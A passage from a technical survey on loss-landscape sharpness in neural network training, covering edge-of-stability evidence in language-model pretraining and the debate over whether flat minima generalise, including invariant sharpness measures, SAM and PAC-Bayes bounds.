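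Because the line search takes little compute, Kalra and colleagues could apply it to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of its 4 trillion tokens and the 50-billion-token stage that followed. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale. It does not show that OLMo-2 trained at the edge of stability, because they used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and had to rebuild Adam's running averages. The learning rate also decayed after warm-up, which by itself raises the threshold.

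Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested for the edge of stability directly at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each batch with its second-order Taylor expansion and ran the optimiser on this simplified loss at a range of learning rates. They took the lowest learning rate at which the weights diverged as their estimate of the limit. They used this method rather than comparing the preconditioned sharpness with 38/η because variation between batches can move the real threshold.

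Negative curvature complicates this test. Along a direction with curvature −c, each gradient step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, so the simplified loss diverges at every learning rate, even though real training does not. Cai and colleagues therefore estimated the most negative eigenvalue and added a quadratic penalty just large enough to cancel it. After warm-up, that eigenvalue was at most a tenth as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues had found negative eigenvalues at least as large in magnitude as the positive ones in a model of similar size. Sampling may explain part of the disagreement, since the smallest eigenvalue is lower on average for a single batch than for the full data.

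At many checkpoints the estimated limit was close to the learning rate in use. In one illustration, the simulation stayed stable at the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. But there were three kinds of exception:

- After a large enough drop in the learning rate, the limit stayed well above the new rate for the rest of the run. After some smaller drops, it came back down to meet it.
- With the smallest model, the edge was common at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 but largely absent at 256. Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and other settings to each batch size, so this does not contradict the small-batch results for momentum.
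- At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued, but such high rates gave a worse final loss.

The third case shows that the threshold is not a strict limit, even after allowing for batch noise, although exceeding it tenfold was still harmful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked curvature from the start of training, mainly in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Sharpness was very low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. With a warm-up of only 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of the warm-up, more severely at higher learning rates. They conclude that warm-up keeps the learning rate low until the sharp early phase is over. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak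 learning rate up to 2⁻⁸, but grew no further at 2⁻⁷.

The OLMo-2 measurements show both the early fall and progressive sharpening, one after the other, although Zhou and colleagues present the fall as contrary to progressive sharpening. The warm-up evidence is weakened because the plots show eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, while the stability condition in the same paper uses the preconditioned Hessian.

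Later in training, noise mattered more than stability. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and doing both by a factor of 4 all gave almost the same loss curve. A lower learning rate can therefore help by reducing noise even when the curvature would permit a higher one. Zhou and colleagues also report that smaller batches led to wider valleys in the loss. They measured width along a random direction, where the curvature reflects the average eigenvalue rather than the largest.

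Critical sharpness has also helped with choosing a data mixture. When a model trains on new data, one can search for the smallest step that raises its loss on the old data. Kalra and colleagues did this for OLMo-2 with mixtures of mathematics and general pretraining text. A mixture with about 70 per cent pretraining text allowed the largest step that was safe for all the tasks they measured. In actual training runs, about 60 per cent gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

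### Testing whether a bound can set the learning rate

A learning rate that lowers the loss at every step is not necessarily a good one. In a 2024 test by Roulet and others, cited by Kalra and colleagues, setting η to 2 divided by the directional sharpness throughout training beat a constant learning rate but not the usual schedules of warm-up and decay. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, using a version of Muon without momentum. In models with 22 and 130 million parameters, raising the learning rate partway through a run could increase the loss at first but lower the final validation loss.

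These results make it unlikely that the safe step from a proved bound is also the best step. A bound could still be useful if it were too large by about the same factor for every network. One could then measure that factor once on a small model and use it with the bound to predict the learning rate for other networks.

An experiment could test whether a Hessian bound predicts a good learning rate. Before training, the experimenter would compute a bound for each of many networks that differ in depth, width, initial weights, data and batch size. Each bound would use the norm that matches the optimiser and cover a region that the run provably does not leave. The experimenter would then fit a single constant on the smallest network, train the others at the predicted learning rates without further tuning, and compare their final losses with the best from a full search. Large and colleagues' tests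 of the modular norm were only a partial version of this experiment, because they found their learning rates by search.

The prediction would also have to be more accurate than rules that need less compute, such as a formula that uses only width and depth, or a line search at the start of training, which takes a few forward passes. The most informative cases would be pairs of networks for which the bound and the line search give opposite answers about which can take larger steps. If the bound were right for most of those pairs, it would contain information about the learning rate that the line search misses.

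## Whether low sharpness predicts generalisation

The claim that flat minima generalise can mean that sharpness correlates with test error across trained networks, that lowering sharpness reduces test error, or that an upper bound on sharpness guarantees a low test error. The correlation is the weakest claim, because it could arise from a setting such as the learning rate that affects both. The guarantee is the strongest, because it has to hold for every network that satisfies the bound, and a single counterexample refutes it.

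### Rescaling a ReLU network

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) based their argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* on this fact. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing all the weights in the next layer by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so its test error stays the same.

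The loss Hessian does change. Second derivatives in two first-layer weights are divided by α², those in two second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and the mixed ones stay the same. If a first-layer weight has second derivative 1 at some minimum, setting α = 0.001 raises it to a million. The largest eigenvalue is then at least a million, because it is at least as large as any diagonal entry. Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent whose sharpness exceeds any chosen number. In the two-weight network, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are an example of equivalent minima with different sharpness.

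Dinh and colleagues show that other measures of flatness have similar problems:

- At a minimum the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so rescaling can raise it without limit too.
- In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so it does not help to ignore a few large ones.
- Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum in 1997 by the size of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network this region extends along the rescaled copies of the weights and has infinite volume, so every minimum is equally flat.
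- Keskar and colleagues used the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε. If rescaling shrinks the first layer to length ε, a step of that length sets the whole layer to zero and the output becomes constant.

Dinh and colleagues found no such counterexample for a version of Keskar's measure that searches only a random subspace.

Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by α > 0 and the second by 1/α can leave the network's function unchanged while changing its sharpness. If the layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace of the Hessian, rescaling changes their sum to T₁/α² + α²T₂. This sum can grow without limit, but it never falls below 2√(T₁T₂). Rescaling therefore shows that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that flat minima can generalise badly.

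Normalisation removes this limit. Weight normalisation, for example, stores a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, where s is its length and v gives its direction. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature in v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any non-zero curvature in v arbitrarily low or high.

### Which minimum training reaches

A common reply to Dinh and colleagues is that training is more likely to reach some equivalent minima than others. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 200, so it will not settle at a minimum where the sharpness is a million. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that standard algorithms find, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Their argument rules out a general law linking low sharpness to generalisation, but not a correlation among trained networks.

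*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) explains which minimum stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. The label for an input x is Vx plus random noise, where V is a fixed matrix. At every global minimum, the product of the weight matrices maps each training input x to Vx, but these minima can be arbitrarily sharp.

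Xu and colleagues approximate SGD with a small learning rate η as minimising

L + (η/4) · average of ‖g_B‖²,

where g_B is the gradient on a random batch. The loss L is the same at all global minima, so the second term decides between them, and SGD ends where the batch gradients fluctuate least. Full-batch gradient descent has no such preference, because its gradient is zero at every minimum.

Low fluctuation is not the same as low curvature. At a global minimum, the remaining errors are the noise in the labels. If this noise is independent across outputs and has variance σⱼ² in output j, then

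average squared gradient of one example = Σⱼ σⱼ² · average of ‖∇fⱼ‖²,

trace of the loss Hessian = Σⱼ average of ‖∇fⱼ‖².

When all the variances are equal, the two sums are proportional, so SGD reaches the minimum with the smallest trace. When the variances differ, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by shrinking the gradients of the noisy outputs and enlarging those of the others, which can raise the trace.

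The table applies the formulas of Xu and colleagues to a two-layer network with two outputs, where V is the identity matrix and the two inputs are uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise in each output | Trace at the minimum SGD selects | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 100 | 146 | 72 |

The flattest minimum has a trace of 8 and a sharpness of 2 in every row. In the last row, SGD selects a minimum 36 times as sharp, although the network computes the same function at both. All minima in this model have the same test error, so which one SGD selects does not affect generalisation.

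The final sharpness in this model does not depend on the starting weights. Sharpness rises during training if the network starts out flatter than its final state and falls if it starts out sharper, so a rise or fall alone does not show a preference for sharp or flat minima. The two-weight network has only one output, so the noise cannot be uneven across outputs, and noisy labels would therefore move SGD along the curve ab = 1 towards balanced weights.

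Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer, and the trace rose as the label noise became more uneven. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise. They suggest that language data may also raise the trace, because a word such as "the" is much easier to predict than a noun. The theory assumes a small learning rate and stable training, so it does not cover the edge of stability.

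### Measures that do not depend on rescaling

Other researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues by designing measures that have the same value at every rescaled copy of a network. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the largest rise in the loss when each weight may change in proportion to its own size. In the two-weight network, changing a by a fraction s and b by a fraction t gives the output ab(1 + s)(1 + t), which for given s and t depends only on the product ab. If s² + t² is at most ρ², the largest rise in the loss is about ρ² at every minimum.

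*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two other invariant measures. Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, multiplies the curvature in one layer by the inner products of that layer's weights. A higher value means a sharper minimum, despite the name. For the output weight b of the two-weight network, it is b² · a², which is 1 at every minimum. The Fisher–Rao norm uses gradients instead of the Hessian to measure how fast the loss on a typical example changes when all the weights grow in proportion.

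Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define a measure that is invariant under any smooth change of coordinates:

tr(G⁻¹H).

Here G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. At a minimum of the loss, a change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel. Ahmed and colleagues report that, for small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, their measure tracked generalisation in ways the ordinary trace did not.

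However, the exact measure cannot distinguish between networks that fit their training data. For cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix on the training inputs equals the Gauss–Newton term of the loss Hessian. Once the model-curvature term is negligible, H equals G, and tr(G⁻¹H) is simply the number of parameters. (If G has no inverse, as in many large networks, the measure is undefined.)

Ahmed and colleagues compute a version that keeps only the diagonal entries and adds a constant λ to each entry of G to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. If H equals G, a parameter with curvature h contributes h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.001, a curvature of 0.1 contributes 0.99 and a curvature of 0.00001 contributes 0.0099. The result is roughly the number of parameters with curvature above λ. Rescaling a layer changes h but not λ, so this version is only approximately invariant, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge.

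Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how uneven the eigenvalues are instead of how large they are. They divide each eigenvalue of one layer's Hessian by the trace, which gives numbers pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute

log(Σ pᵢ^α)/(α − 1).

Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with an order α that the user chooses. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their sum. With α = 2, the eigenvalues 10, 1, 0 and 0 give −0.18, and so do 1,000, 100, 0 and 0. Four equal nonzero eigenvalues give −1.39 whatever their size. An upper bound on the spectral norm therefore does not limit Rényi sharpness.

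### Confidence lowers curvature

Rescaling changes the sharpness without changing the function. With cross-entropy, a classifier can also lower its sharpness by becoming more confident, because the outer curvature p(1 − p) shrinks as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1. This happens whether or not the classifier does better on new data.

Suppose a classifier gives every training example a score of 2 in favour of the correct class, so p = 0.88. On new data, it gives the same score to the correct class for 90 per cent of examples and to the wrong class for the other 10 per cent. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant greater than 1 increases every score but changes no decisions.

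| Factor on the last layer | p(1 − p) in training | Gauss–Newton curvature in the hidden weights, relative to the first row | Test error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 1 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 0.011 | 10% | 1.00 |

The third column falls more slowly than the second because larger output weights make the network's output more sensitive to the hidden weights. In the last row, the curvature of the hidden layers is about 1/90 of its original value. The test loss there has tripled because the network now assigns very high probability to its wrong predictions. The flatter network has the larger generalisation gap if the gap is defined as test loss minus training loss.

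Most invariant measures have the same weakness. Relative flatness falls by the same factor as the third column, and the Fisher–Rao norm falls by a factor of about 500. Rényi sharpness for the last layer stays the same in this example because p(1 − p) shrinks equally for every training example. In a real network, p(1 − p) would shrink by different amounts for different examples, and the least confident examples would dominate the Hessian.

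Under cross-entropy loss, weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the examples) can improve test accuracy while raising the curvature, because they can keep predicted probabilities further from 1. Squared loss avoids this effect because its curvature with respect to the network's outputs is constant.

### The correlation studies

Most recent studies use Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of networks agrees if the sharper network also has the larger generalisation gap. The coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten networks form 45 pairs, so if 36 agree and 9 disagree, the coefficient is 0.6.

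According to Zhang and colleagues, an early large study by Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that flatness correlated with generalisation more strongly than measures based on weight norms, margins or optimisation. The study compared networks of different widths and depths, trained without data augmentation. Its most successful measure was 1/σ², where σ is the largest amount of noise in the weights that keeps the average training loss below a fixed level. If that level is 0.1 and the training loss is zero, the second-order approximation gives 1/σ² = 5 · tr(H). The result therefore supports the trace as a predictor more than it supports the spectral norm.

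*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. The experiments measured several definitions of adaptive sharpness on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They also covered two pretrained models, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which correlated positively or negatively with generalisation depending on the task.

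At the edge of stability, full-batch gradient descent with learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 tends to produce sharpness near 200, 100 and 50. If larger learning rates lower test error on one task and raise it on another, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error is 1 on the first task and -1 on the second. In both cases, sharpness adds nothing to what the learning rate already predicts about test error.

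Mason-Williams and colleagues controlled for some of these differences. They trained ten networks with each method, using the same ten combinations of starting weights and data order every time. The table gives average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
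|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks had the lowest test accuracy, and the sharpest had the highest. The sharper networks were also better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images, except that weight decay alone improved only the calibration. Sharper models can therefore generalise well, even when sharpness is measured in ways that rescaling cannot change.

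Mason-Williams and colleagues explain them by the complexity of the function a network learns. In one test, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the rings narrowed. Sharpness can therefore come from a tight decision boundary that the task requires, as well as from memorised noise.

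However, the cross-entropy effect may explain much of the image results. The networks trained with augmentation fitted the original images less closely, so the probabilities they gave the correct labels were probably further from 1. The difference is larger on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where augmentation lowered training accuracy from 99.9 to 70.8 per cent and raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 25.9, while test accuracy hardly changed. SAM and the baseline both reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their training losses could still differ.

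The pattern had exceptions. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and raised test accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a very small SAM radius produced networks that were slightly flatter and slightly better than the baseline. A very large radius produced a Fisher–Rao norm of 14.8 but a test accuracy of only 62.9 per cent.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 108 when 20 per cent of the labels were random, but they calculated it with the original labels. The networks had learned to give many of these images a different label, so the gradient was bound to be large. Relative flatness avoids this problem because the last layer's curvature under cross-entropy does not depend on the labels. Relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47 when all the labels were random. By this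 measure, a network that had learned nothing about the real classes was about 60 times flatter than the one with 88.6 per cent test accuracy.

Rényi sharpness has the most favourable recent results. Zhang and colleagues varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay for several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They also tested two collections of models that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied: 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP. In all these settings, they found that Rényi sharpness correlated strongly with the generalisation gap and that older measures correlated less well.

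Zhang and colleagues chose the value of α that gave the highest correlation in each case. They gave SAM sharpness and adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by choosing the best radius from 13 values. These choices inflate the correlations, because the best of many results partly reflects chance. They report that α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 worked well across tasks, so a fair test would fix one of these values and one layer in advance, then measure new networks.

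The same experiments are evidence against the original description-length argument. A larger determinant of the Hessian means a smaller region of low loss around the minimum, so the generalisation gap should be larger under Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on all six tasks, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.61. Overconfidence could explain this result, since it shrinks the Hessian on the training data and increases the loss on wrong predictions.

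To show a useful correlation between low sharpness and generalisation, a study would have to find it among networks with the same training loss, learning rate, batch size and augmentation method. The correlation would also have to hold on tasks where a good decision boundary is complicated, unlike the task Omae and colleagues used for their 13-parameter networks.

### Whether lowering sharpness helps

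Rescaling a trained network's weights can change its sharpness arbitrarily without changing its test error, so low sharpness at the end of training cannot itself make a network accurate. A causal claim has to be about the training process, for example that penalising sharpness leads to a different function with lower test error.

The main evidence that low sharpness predicts generalisation is SAM's success in image classification. But Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM raised both invariant measures of sharpness on CIFAR-10, even as it raised test accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. They suggest that SAM makes the network robust in certain important directions without making it flatter overall. In language models, Singh and colleagues found that SAM gave the lowest sharpness but the worst loss.

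Zhang and colleagues compare test accuracies on CIFAR-100, including that of Eigen-SAM, a SAM variant designed to lower the largest eigenvalue more effectively.

| Network | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM | Rényi SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 83.7% |

Eigen-SAM did no better than SAM on any of the three networks. If a lower top eigenvalue caused the improvement, Eigen-SAM should have done better, provided it lowered the eigenvalue further than SAM did. Rényi SAM, which Zhang and colleagues designed to make the eigenvalues more even, did slightly better than SAM, but it uses squared gradients as a rough substitute for the Hessian. Its settings also varied between networks while SAM's did not, so the small gains may come from tuning.

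A stronger experiment would lower one sharpness measure by the same amount in several different ways, starting from the same weights and ending at the same training loss. If test error fell by a similar amount each time, sharpness would be a plausible cause. If the result depended on the method, some other effect of the method would be the better explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues used matched runs to show how each regulariser affects sharpness and accuracy, but not how sharpness affects accuracy. They describe the causal question as unresolved.

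### What a guarantee would need

An upper bound on sharpness alone cannot guarantee low test error for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Suppose a network has memorised random labels, so it fits every training example but does no better than chance on new data. If its last layer is multiplied by a constant c, then as c grows, p(1 − p) falls exponentially, where p is the predicted probability of a class, while the response to the hidden weights adds only a factor of c². The sharpness therefore tends to zero, eventually satisfying any positive upper bound, while the test error stays at chance.

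The approximate PAC-Bayes penalty D · √(tr(H)/n) does not rule out such a network either. As c grows, the trace falls exponentially while D, the distance from the starting weights, grows only in proportion to c, so the penalty also tends to zero. The PAC-Bayes theorem is correct, so the error must come from the Taylor approximation. The best noise level grows as the trace shrinks, and the noise eventually moves the weights far outside the region where the approximation holds.

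A guarantee therefore needs a curvature bound over the whole region the noise reaches. With D = 1, 50,000 training examples and 100 million parameters, a spectral-norm bound must be at most 0.000005 to keep the penalty within 0.1. Full-batch training at the edge of stability with η = 0.01 gives a sharpness of about 200, which is 40 million times larger.

Even a tight spectral-norm bound would therefore fail in this case. A regional bound on the trace could succeed, because it does not treat every direction as the sharpest. It would also have to give a useful value without using the test data, and it could not guarantee a low test error for the network that memorised random labels.
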